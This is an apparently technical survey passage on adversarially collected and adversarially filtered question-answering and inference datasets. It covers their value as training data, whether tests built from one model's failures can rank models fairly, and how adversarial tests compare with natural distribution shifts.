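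Bartolo and colleagues also got their most encouraging results from D(BiDAF), and Kaushik and colleagues used no adversary as weak as BiDAF. When Bartolo and colleagues used BERT or RoBERTa as the adversary, they too found little or no gain on NaturalQuestions. Nobody has repeated the randomised experiment with a weak adversary, so the benefit of D(BiDAF) on NaturalQuestions could still be real.

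A less obvious difference is the data used to train the adversary models. Bartolo and colleagues trained theirs on SQuAD, where BERT got 82.7% of the questions exactly right, so workers had to find questions that crowdworkers hadn't already asked many times. Kaushik and colleagues trained theirs on the Google searches in NaturalQuestions. Their BERT model scored 73.3 on new questions of that kind but only 32.5 on the standard set, hardly better than on the random adversarial set (29.6), so workers could often beat it with an ordinary question. The size of this drop is uncertain, because the same model scored 63.8 on the standard questions in the ELECTRA comparison. But ELECTRA also scored only slightly higher on standard questions (44.8) than on random adversarial ones (40.2).

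One of the questions that fooled ELECTRA was "Who directed the first two episodes of six?" The passage, about a television series called *Six*, says that Lesli Linka Glatter directed the first two episodes. Questions like this are no harder than most in SQuAD, so the fooled sets may contain fewer difficult questions than AdversarialQA does, which would make them worse training data.

The randomised experiment is still stronger evidence about the effect of an adversary than the study by Bartolo and colleagues. Its groups differed only in the task, and it tested twelve datasets, while their study tested three outside AdversarialQA, one of which was SQuAD.

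Most of the remaining conflict is explained by how the adversarial questions were mixed with other data, since a smaller share of them can do less harm. They made up about a tenth of the data when Bartolo and colleagues combined SQuAD with one part of AdversarialQA, and a third when Kaushik and colleagues combined theirs with NaturalQuestions. In a follow-up by Bartolo and others, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), adding all 30,000 AdversarialQA training questions to SQuAD even raised RoBERTa's average on six of the MRQA datasets from 60.9 to 64.2 F1, with a gain of ten points on NaturalQuestions.

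That comparison has no control group, though. The larger training set had 30,000 extra questions, and nobody measured the effect of adding 30,000 ordinary ones instead. The randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues shows why this matters. Adding the fooled set to NaturalQuestions raised BERT's average from 20.2 to 29.3, but adding the standard set instead raised it to 35.4.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

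Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in one round, against fixed models. Wallace, who had led the Quizbowl project, suspected that the benefits take more than one round to appear. Workers can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed model. Retraining the model between rounds, as Nie and colleagues had done three times, should make workers look for new weaknesses.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this with twenty rounds of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. To make that many rounds practical, they used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. In each round, one group of workers wrote 550 statements without a model, another wrote 550 to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third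 wrote 550 to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers updated after every round. Other workers then checked the labels, which left about 7,000 examples per group.

In the last round, one worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. Another, writing against the updated model, wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." Both statements follow from the paragraph, but the second requires counting relatives, and the model got it wrong.

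The researchers and five invited specialists wrote the final test, 979 statements about the same ten paragraphs, without a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples produced the best results. By the twentieth, the model trained on examples from the updated-adversary group was clearly ahead. It got 84.4% correct and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on fixed-adversary examples scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

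This is good evidence that adversarial examples can improve results on a test that isn't adversarial, especially since the ordinary group had the larger training set, with 7,684 checked examples compared with 6,911 for the updated-adversary group. The adversarial examples also helped other models. ALBERT, a different pretrained network, scored 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated one.

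Wallace and colleagues found likely reasons in the examples. Those written against the updated model used more varied vocabulary and more complex grammar, and the grammatical complexity increased with each round. Their labels were also harder to guess from the statement alone. A model that did not see the paragraph guessed correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary examples.

But the improvement was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two existing inference tests with other passages, all three models scored about the same as before the twenty rounds. Each model had seen about 700 examples per paragraph, far more than any practical dataset could include. The experiment shows that adversarial collection covers a small area more thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues hoped that the same would happen with many more passages, but they didn't test that or question answering. Each adversarial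 example also cost about twice as much.

### Adversarial questions without human writers

The cost matters because adding more AdversarialQA questions soon yields smaller gains. RoBERTa's scores began to level off after about 5,000 to 6,000 adversarial questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only half a point. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* used the existing questions to train a model to write more.

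A first network picks out spans of a SQuAD passage that could serve as answers. BART, a pretrained text-generating network further trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions, then writes a question for each span. The questions it is trained on affect its style. Given a passage about the actors who played the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*, a version trained only on SQuAD wrote, "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" A version trained only on AdversarialQA wrote, "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?"

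Many generated questions don't match their intended answer, so six trained question-answering models answer each one. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If fewer than five do, but at least two models agree on another answer, that becomes the new reference answer. Otherwise, the program discards the question. This left 314,811 questions. The researchers trained RoBERTa on these first, and then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

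| Training questions | D(BiDAF), F1 | D(BERT), F1 | D(RoBERTa), F1 | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, after 314,811 generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, after a further 1.5 million | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The last column gives the average worker's success rate in a new experiment. Each of 135 workers was randomly assigned to one of the four models, wrote questions for it, and earned a bonus for each valid question it got wrong. The rates are far below the 44% of attempts that beat RoBERTa in 2020, partly because workers in 2020 had to keep trying until they succeeded.

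Training on the generated questions halved the success rate of new human adversaries, who weren't limited to the tactics in AdversarialQA. This is better evidence of robustness than another gain on the same test set. The exact rates are less certain, since only 30 to 40 people tested each model, and the model trained on 1.5 million more generated questions was easier to fool than the one trained without them. Training on AdversarialQA alone more than doubled RoBERTa's F1 on D(RoBERTa) but lowered the adversaries' success rate by only three points. Large gains on a fixed set of adversarial questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles new ones.

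The generated questions also improved RoBERTa's results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 F1 points on SearchQA. This improvement is hard to attribute to their adversarial style, because nobody selected the questions for making a model fail, and the filter favours those to which several models give the same answer. The MRQA comparison also lacks a model trained on the same number of generated questions in SQuAD's style. A smaller experiment included that control, using 87,000 generated questions and no human-written ones. Training on questions that imitated AdversarialQA instead of SQuAD raised the score on D(RoBERTa) from 22.3 to 33.3 but lowered the score on SQuAD from 82.6 to 80.1, a similar trade-off to that seen with human-written questions.

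### When adversarial questions are worth collecting

More recent projects have language models write difficult questions for other language models or for themselves. In *SPICE* (2025), one model alternates between writing questions from a document and answering them without seeing the document, and trains on the results. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to teach a small one, LLaMA3-8B, about three commercial contracts. The stronger model repeatedly rewrote each question to widen the difference between the two models' answers. The small model then trained on the final questions with the stronger model's answers.

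LLaMA3-8B correctly answered 69.5% of a set of legal questions about the contracts without this training and 82.7% with it. Grari and colleagues also had a strong model write challenging questions without reference to the small model's mistakes. Training on those gave 75.8%, even though they contained 50% more text. The advantage is large, but the test has only 491 questions and covers the same three contracts as the training.

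Wallace and colleagues found their improvement under the same condition, with training and test questions about the same few texts. Adversarial questions are most clearly useful when a system has to master a limited body of material and its developers can keep finding and correcting its mistakes. They also help when the system will face people trying to defeat it, or questions like DROP's that word matching can't answer. For general reading ability, the randomised experiment suggests that the money is better spent on ordinary questions. A developer who already has adversarial questions should train a pretrained model on them together with a much larger set of ordinary ones, and should keep the unsuccessful attempts as well as the successful ones.

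## Whether a test built from one model's failures can rank models

AdversarialQA is used for testing as well as training, and people usually use test scores to rank models. But D(BERT) contains only questions that BERT got wrong, so BERT's score on it is zero by construction, which isn't true of other models. How much this distorts a comparison depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes as BERT, and on how many of BERT's "mistakes" are errors in the reference answers.

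### Two effects of keeping only the failures

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. A now scores 0%. If B's errors are independent of A's, B scores 80% on those 200. If B makes exactly the same errors as A, B also scores 0%. The two models are equally good in both cases, so B's new score only measures how much its errors overlap with A's.

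This can also put other models in the wrong order. Suppose C answers 70% of the original questions correctly and its errors are independent of A's, while D answers 90% correctly and all of its 100 errors are among A's 200. On the new test C scores 70% and D scores 50%, so D ranks below C even though C makes three times as many errors on the original questions.

Unlike in this example, people wrote AdversarialQA's questions to be difficult rather than drawing them from a fixed pool. Even a model with quite different weaknesses from the adversary's would therefore score below its usual level, but it would still have an advantage over a model that shares those weaknesses.

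The second effect is that keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share of wrong reference answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled and a model answers all 30 correctly, so the scoring counts them as errors. If the model is right on 90% of the other 970 questions, it makes 97 real errors. A test built from its "failures" then has 127 questions, of which 30, or about 24%, are mislabelled. If the model is right on 98% of the other questions, it makes only about 19 real errors, and about 61% of the test is mislabelled. The share rises because a more accurate model makes fewer real errors while the number of mislabelled questions stays the same. A perfect reader would score about 39% on this second test.

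Having other people answer the kept questions removes many of the mislabelled ones. For AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues kept a validation or test question if at least one of three checkers gave the writer's answer. Suppose each checker independently gives the writer's answer 10% of the time when it is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right (both rates are invented). Then 27% of the mislabelled questions remain, since 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, and so do over 99% of the correctly labelled ones. If 24% of the questions were mislabelled before this check, 8% are afterwards, and if 61% were, 30% are.

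Requiring two of the three checkers to agree with the writer would lower those shares to about 1% and 5%, but it would also discard a tenth of the good questions, presumably the hardest. Bartolo and colleagues accepted that even their lenient rule would discard some valid questions, and between 12% and 17% of questions failed it.

### Retrained copies of the same model

Bartolo and colleagues also tested how much their questions depended on the particular copy of the model that people wrote against. They trained each adversary model ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. These are the results on the validation questions:

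| Model and test | Exact match, original copy | Exact match, retrained copies | F1, retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF on D(BiDAF) | 0.0 | 10.7 | 20.4 |
| BERT on D(BERT) | 0.0 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa on D(RoBERTa) | 0.0 | 15.7 | 25.8 |

The scores of the retrained copies varied by only about a point between runs. There is no reason to think that the original BERT was a worse reader than its copies, but it scored almost 20 points lower. The adversary's score of zero therefore can't be used to compare it with other models. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models as adversaries, so that the test would depend less on the quirks of one copy.

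Replacing the original with a retrained copy doesn't make the comparison fair, though, because the copies share its design and, for BERT and RoBERTa, its pretraining. The scores of BERT and RoBERTa on each other's questions show this. All of the following are average F1 scores over ten new training runs, so the bad luck of the original copies plays no part:

| Test | BERT, trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD | BERT, trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA | RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA |
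|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.9 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| D(BiDAF) | 60.5 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| D(BERT) | 35.9 | 43.5 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| D(RoBERTa) | 28.9 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 52.7 |

After training on SQuAD, RoBERTa leads BERT by about four points on D(BiDAF), whose questions were written against neither model. Its lead doubles on the questions written against BERT, but BERT is ahead on those written against RoBERTa. Training on AdversarialQA narrows the gaps but doesn't change which model leads on each part. Bartolo and colleagues concluded that each type of model may have its own weaknesses.

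RoBERTa scores clearly higher than BERT on D(BERT) but slightly lower on D(RoBERTa), so their ranking depends on which test is used. This is a serious problem when two models are close, but it matters much less when comparing different generations of models. BiDAF, trained on the same data, scored 17.3 on D(BERT) and 16.8 on D(RoBERTa), well below both newer models on each test.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

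In 2021 Bowman and Dahl argued against building benchmarks, the shared tests that research groups use to compare models, from one model's failures. In their view, if one system clearly outscores another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The benchmark therefore has to cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires, have reliable reference answers, and be large enough to detect the differences that matter. They add that it should not favour models with harmful social biases. They say that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for building such a benchmark.

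A test doesn't have to be built from a model's failures to rank models. With enough examples, a test can separate two models that both answer most questions correctly. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% also removes a twentieth of the errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, even if the annotators work fast. Avoiding this expense is a large part of the appeal of collecting failures.

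Selecting questions that one model fails is not enough to make a good test. The model may fail a question because it is mislabelled or ambiguous, and the selection also removes questions the model already answers well. If BERT is good at dates, few questions about dates will get into a test written against BERT, and a later model could be bad at dates without losing many points. Skills that earlier models have mastered are still part of reading, so a test without them doesn't cover the whole task.

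Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for both automatic filters and people writing against a model, but this premise applies more strongly to the filters, which can only delete examples. A person can write a question that combines a skill the model has with one it lacks. For example, the AdversarialQA question about which of two chairs was elected earlier requires a reader to find two dates and compare them. But human writers also narrow the range of questions, as the drop in "when" questions in AdversarialQA showed.

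Bowman and Dahl's last premise is about the incentive for developers, who can reach the top of such a benchmark by building a model that makes either fewer errors than the adversary or different ones. For example, a developer could avoid any text used to pretrain the adversary, hoping that the new model will make different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl describe this as a possibility, not as something developers had done. The results for BERT and RoBERTa suggest that being different from the adversary does raise a model's score, but only by a few points.

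They conclude that researchers should repair ordinary benchmarks directly, with better collection methods, more label checking and larger test sets. They also see a use for occasional adversarial competitions, in which people write questions against each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures. This avoids the selection effect, since every system faces questions written against it. The follow-up study by Bartolo and others compared its four models in this way.

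### The case for more rounds

Bowman and Dahl's main example was Dynabench, the online platform for writing questions against models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) present the platform in *Dynabench* and answer many of the same objections. They propose to keep adding rounds, as Nie and colleagues had done for Adversarial NLI, so that if a model scores well through some new quirk, writers can exploit that quirk in the next round.

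A model might improve on the latest questions but forget how to answer earlier ones. To catch this, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, and on any good fixed test. They compare this to software testing, where developers shouldn't throw away old tests just because they have new ones. To keep the questions from fitting one model too closely, they recommend using several models with different designs as adversaries, and they had begun doing this with two models in a fourth round of Adversarial NLI. They admit that they can't account for models that don't exist yet, and they think a group of current models is a reasonable substitute only if those models are already fairly good.

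Testing on every round only partly addresses the point about solved skills, because a skill the first adversary already had may never appear in any round. The fixed test has to cover such skills. Kiela and colleagues in effect accept this, since they would ideally combine adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably ones people had asked naturally.

The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Kiela and colleagues consider a model's average performance much less interesting than its worst, because people will rely on these systems in critical settings. Bowman and Dahl want to know how well a model does the task as a whole. A test built from one model's failures suits the first purpose better, but it shows the worst case only for that model and is just a set of hard questions for any other.

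Dynabench's validated error rate avoids this. It is the number of a model's errors that other people have confirmed, divided by the number of examples written against it, including those it got right. Over the first two rounds of question answering, the rate was 33.7%. The rate depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are, so it can only rank models if similar people write against each of them under the same conditions. Kiela and colleagues also warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the writing interfaces and adversary models differed.

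In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed mathematically how much repeated rounds can achieve. In their model, developers can always train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find all the cases that this classifier gets wrong, and the organisers mix them into the data for the next round. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers. After three rounds, the error of this vote is guaranteed to be of order ε² (if ε is 10%, ε² is 1%), because the majority is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong.

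After that, the guarantee stops improving. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow, because later classifiers lose what earlier ones had learned. In their simulations with images and inference examples, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect solution existed. Wallace and colleagues found that an updated adversary became useful only after the fourth round, which is compatible with the theorem because the theorem describes the worst case and real data can give better results.

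They also proved a version of the label calculation for repeated rounds. If a share δ of the examples has random labels, and δ is larger than ε, these examples come to make up a substantial part of the collected data, because no classifier can learn them and they keep turning up among the failures. The proofs concern the quality of the resulting models, not their ranking, but a test set collected this way would contain the same bad examples.

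### Filtering with eighteen adversaries

AdversarialQA has only three adversaries because paying people to write questions against each new model is expensive. An automatic filter is easier to repeat with many models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with AFLite, an algorithm that removes the easy examples from an existing dataset.

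AFLite uses the adversary model to turn each example into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and has them predict the labels of examples they haven't seen. The predictability of an example is

correct predictions for the example / all predictions for the example.

AFLite removes examples whose predictability reaches a threshold, then repeats the process on the rest until a round removes very few. Phang and colleagues adapted it for test sets by training the classifiers only on training examples and applying the same threshold to the test examples.

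The researchers used 18 pretrained models as adversaries, from a very small version of RoBERTa to the large DeBERTa models that were then among the strongest. For each adversary, they filtered two inference datasets (MNLI and SNLI) and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA), then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. They trained the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering and averaged the results over several runs.

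The filter made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest DeBERTa model. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

But the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. When a model came from the same pretrained network as the adversary, it usually fell several places and never rose. The exceptions were mostly the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. The BERT and RoBERTa results suggest the same pattern, but with far fewer models.

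Some of the instability in the rankings may be noise. If 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order changed. But noise alone would sometimes have moved a model up on the test built from its own failures, and that didn't happen.

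Phang and colleagues measured how much people agreed on examples from MNLI and SNLI, where five annotators labelled each test example. Agreement was high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever model was the adversary. On the examples it kept, agreement was lower when the adversary was stronger, as expected from the label calculation. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard enough for people to make careless mistakes. They suggested collecting more labels for them and asking models to predict how people's answers divide, since a single "correct" label hides the disagreement.

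Their evidence on AdversarialQA is much weaker. All the models they trained on SQuAD scored lower as the adversary got stronger, and the better models generally stayed ahead. The adversaries seemed to do somewhat worse than their general strength would suggest, but the study tested only two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, and drew no firm conclusion. The adversary's disadvantage is clearer on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, where most models scored near chance and RoBERTa, the adversary, scored markedly below it.

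Filtering a test against one model may distort rankings less among models stronger than that one. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained and tested 20 kinds of model on 32 question-answering datasets and compared the rankings. One dataset, ReCoRD, excludes every example that a model called SAN answered correctly. ReCoRD and SQuAD gave similar rankings for models stronger than SAN, but not for weaker ones. DROP, whose writers had to produce questions that BiDAF could not answer, put nearly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as SQuAD did. That is slightly less agreement than SQuAD had with the other human-written datasets in the comparison, but DROP's emphasis on arithmetic could explain the difference as easily as its use of BiDAF could.

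A stronger model can also still use a shortcut that the filter was supposed to remove. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered a legal exam against one model until that model did no better than chance with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6 could still answer 51.5% of the questions from the options alone.

### Whether people still do better

One way to check a finished test is to give it to many models, and to people, and see whether its questions separate good readers from bad ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this by estimating the skill of everyone who takes a test together with the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability that person or model i answers question j correctly is

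p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ))).

Here βᵢ is the skill of the person or model and θⱼ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, p is 0.5. The discriminability γⱼ determines how steeply p rises with skill. If γⱼ is close to zero, p is about 0.5 for everyone, and the question can't be used to judge who is better.

In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) applied a version of item response theory that also allows for guessing to 29 datasets and 18 models. Two of the three datasets with the most examples able to separate the strongest models were Quoref, whose writers had to write questions that BERT got wrong, and HellaSwag, whose makers had filtered it with a model. They estimated each model's skill from all 29 datasets together, so these examples favour models that are better in general and not just different from the adversary.

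This is good evidence against dismissing every test built with an adversary. However, BERT was one of the weaker models in the comparison, so its handicap on Quoref could make the questions look better at separating weak models from strong ones than they are. Difficulty alone wasn't enough either, since Adversarial NLI had many hard examples but was not among the top three.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, added people to the analysis. They argue that a question is only adversarial if skilled people are more likely to answer it correctly than skilled models are. Their measure, AdvScore, is calculated for each question and then averaged over the dataset:

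AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin μ is the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above average within one's own group. The disagreement δ is the average spread of these probabilities among the most skilled people, and it lowers the score of questions on which they differ. The last term, κ, raises the score of questions that separate skill levels well. Sung and colleagues define it through the area under a curve, but that area equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

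If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, then μ = 0.3. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 2, κ ≈ 0.86 and the AdvScore is 0.3 / 1.1 × 1.86 ≈ 0.51. If the models were ahead by the same margin, the score would be −0.51.

The penalty for disagreement is fairly mild. The average spread of probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so δ can take away at most a third of a score, while κ can almost double it. Ambiguous questions score low mainly because skill hardly helps with them. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. For such a question γ is near zero, so people and models have about the same chance of answering correctly and the margin between them disappears.

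They compared four datasets. The first was a set of Quizbowl questions that Wallace and colleagues collected in 2018. The second, FM2, consists of claims to check against evidence, and the third, Bamboogle, consists of general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. The fourth was their own dataset, AdvQA. Expert trivia writers composed its questions while seeing several models' answers, and 182 of the 399 questions remained after editing and testing.

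| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Separation κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Quizbowl questions | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Bamboogle separates skill levels as well as AdvQA does, but models are now more skilled at it than people. It could still rank models, even though it no longer shows a weakness in them that people don't share.

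To see how the datasets had aged, Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding new models as they appeared, from an early retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The Quizbowl questions had the highest score in 2020, but it then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle scored below zero from 2022 onward. AdvQA declined least, but its writers worked against models in 2023, so its questions had little time to age.

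The scores also depend on which people took part. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 people recruited online answered the AdvQA questions, whereas Bamboogle's human answers came only from crowdworkers. One crowdworker replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, a question GPT-4 answered correctly. A team of trivia experts might well have known the answer. Part of the difference between AdvQA and Bamboogle may therefore come from the people rather than the questions. A fair comparison would need the same people to answer both sets of questions.

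## Adversarial tests compared with natural changes of text

A test can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how they handle text that wasn't written to mislead them. Researchers usually describe a low score on AddSent or AdversarialQA as a lack of robustness. A sceptic could reply that models trained on SQuAD do worse on almost any other questions, and that adversarial questions are just another distribution. The two descriptions are compatible, since Li, Liu and colleagues, in a 2023 survey, treat adversarial robustness as one of several lines of research on out-of-distribution testing.

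The word "robustness" is easier to justify if one specific change causes the drop in accuracy, people hardly notice that change, and models with equal SQuAD scores respond to it differently. The weakness should also matter outside the test, so models that resist distractors should lose less accuracy when text changes for ordinary reasons.

### Paired and unpaired tests

AddSent is a paired test. Every altered passage has an original with the same question and the same answer, so the effect of the added sentence is a simple difference:

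effect = F1(passage, question) − F1(passage + distractor, question).

Anything else that makes the question hard affects both scores. If the reference answer is wrong, for example, a model that reads the passage correctly loses the point both times, so the difference is zero.

AdversarialQA has no such pairs, because its passages come from SQuAD but its questions are new. When trained on SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 86.3 F1 on that dataset and 26.7 on D(RoBERTa). This 60-point fall has several causes. The new questions require more inference, fewer of them ask for dates and names, some have doubtful reference answers, and a copy of RoBERTa had already answered every one of them wrongly. Doubtful answers can't explain the whole fall, because people scored 73.7 on the same questions, 47 points above RoBERTa. But the two RoBERTa scores don't show how much each of the other causes contributed.

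Contrast sets lie between these two designs. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the makers of a dataset edit their test examples by hand, making small changes that usually change the right answer. For the passage about temperatures in Fresno, an editor could replace "record low" in the question with "record high", which moves the answer from January 6, 1913 to July 8, 1905. A model that picks whichever date has more matching words around it may get one version of the question right, but it will have trouble getting both.

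Each edited example in a contrast set is paired with its original, so anyone can see what changed. The edit also changes the right answer and may make the question harder, so a lower score can reflect the extra difficulty as well as a failure to account for the edit. The editors don't need a model's answers to make these changes, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one adversary model.

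### Effective robustness

Pairing identifies the cause of a drop, but comparing drops between models raises another problem. Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better on other data too, so a good score on new data may only mean that the model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this:

effective robustness = S_new − β(S_SQuAD).

S_SQuAD is the model's score on SQuAD and S_new is its score on the shifted data. The function β gives the expected score on the shifted data for a typical model with that SQuAD score. Researchers estimate β by testing many models and fitting a line through the results.

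If models with 85 F1 on SQuAD typically score 60 on questions about product reviews, a model that scores 85 on SQuAD and 65 on the reviews has an effective robustness of 65 − 60 = 5 points. A second model that scores 92 on SQuAD and 70 on the reviews has an effective robustness of zero if 70 is typical for models with its SQuAD score. Someone who only wants correct answers about product reviews should still choose the second model, because it scores higher on them.

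The line often fits better on a scale that stretches the range near 100, because scores bunch together there. A common choice is to replace each score p, written as a fraction, with ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, an improvement from 90 to 95 is as large as one from 50 to about 68.

### New questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the construction of SQuAD four times with different text. They prepared the passages with the original code and gave crowdworkers the same interface, instructions and time per task. The passages came from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD hadn't used, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The questions are new, so these tests are unpaired, but nearly everything except the source text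 stayed the same.

They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, from BiDAF to XLNet, on all four sets. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line based on the SQuAD scores accounts for.

| Source of the passages | Questions | Average F1 points lost by models | F1 points lost by people | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
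| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

Miller and colleagues used the new Wikipedia questions to check whether years of competition on the SQuAD test set had produced models that suited that test set's particular questions. If so, later models should have lost more on the new questions than expected from their SQuAD scores, but the researchers found no sign of this.

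The researchers provided the human scores in this comparison by answering about 1,000 questions from each set. They first practised on 500 SQuAD questions and checked their answers against the reference answers. They scored 95.1 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for the original crowdworkers, so practice with the dataset's conventions probably matters. Their score fell only 0.3 points more on Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia articles, while the models' scores fell about 16 points more.

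It isn't clear why the reviews and Reddit posts were so hard for models. Miller and colleagues found that their questions require more background knowledge. In hand-labelled samples, about a fifth of the questions needed it to connect differently worded phrases, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But reweighting the models' SQuAD results to match the new mix of reasoning types predicted almost none of the drop in scores. Reweighting by answer type predicted a drop of two or three points on Reddit, where the models actually lost 14. Removing badly formed questions from the Amazon set made almost no difference.

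More varied training data helped some models. Miller and colleagues tested some entries from the 2019 MRQA competition, whose training data came from six datasets. The best of these, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, and well above the fitted line. Many of the other entries were no more robust than the SQuAD models.

Miller and colleagues also ran their collection of models on adversarial SQuAD. Each additional point on SQuAD again went with a higher adversarial score, by about 1.5 points, but the models were more scattered around the trend line. R² was 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent, compared with 0.89 for Amazon reviews. Models with similar SQuAD scores therefore differed more on distractors than on unfamiliar text. This supports the view that distractors test something that an ordinary change of source doesn't, but it isn't conclusive,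 because the adversarial tests reuse only 1,000 SQuAD questions and small tests give noisier scores.

Natural text can also produce results that a fitted line doesn't predict. The top XLNet model lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times* questions, far more than other versions of XLNet. Normalising the unusual characters and punctuation in the articles didn't eliminate the drop.

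### What 350 models have in common

Two years later, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, and fifteen shifted datasets. These included the four from Miller and colleagues, NaturalQuestions, DROP, and datasets based on trivia, school exams and medical articles.

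The researchers deliberately left out tests that alter existing examples, such as AddSent, so their results don't cover distracting sentences. They tested two methods that use adversarial training to improve generalisation, RXF and FreeLB. Neither method noticeably raised effective robustness on the fifteen datasets, and neither did changing the architecture. Model size had no strong effect on effective robustness either. Larger fine-tuned models did better on new data, but the improvement was about what their SQuAD scores predicted.

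The exceptions were models that had seen few or no SQuAD examples. Some received only the passage and the question (zero-shot inference), and others also saw a few solved examples in their input, with no change to the network (in-context learning). Both groups were well above the line for fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but they did about equally well on the other datasets. Effective robustness fell when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16.

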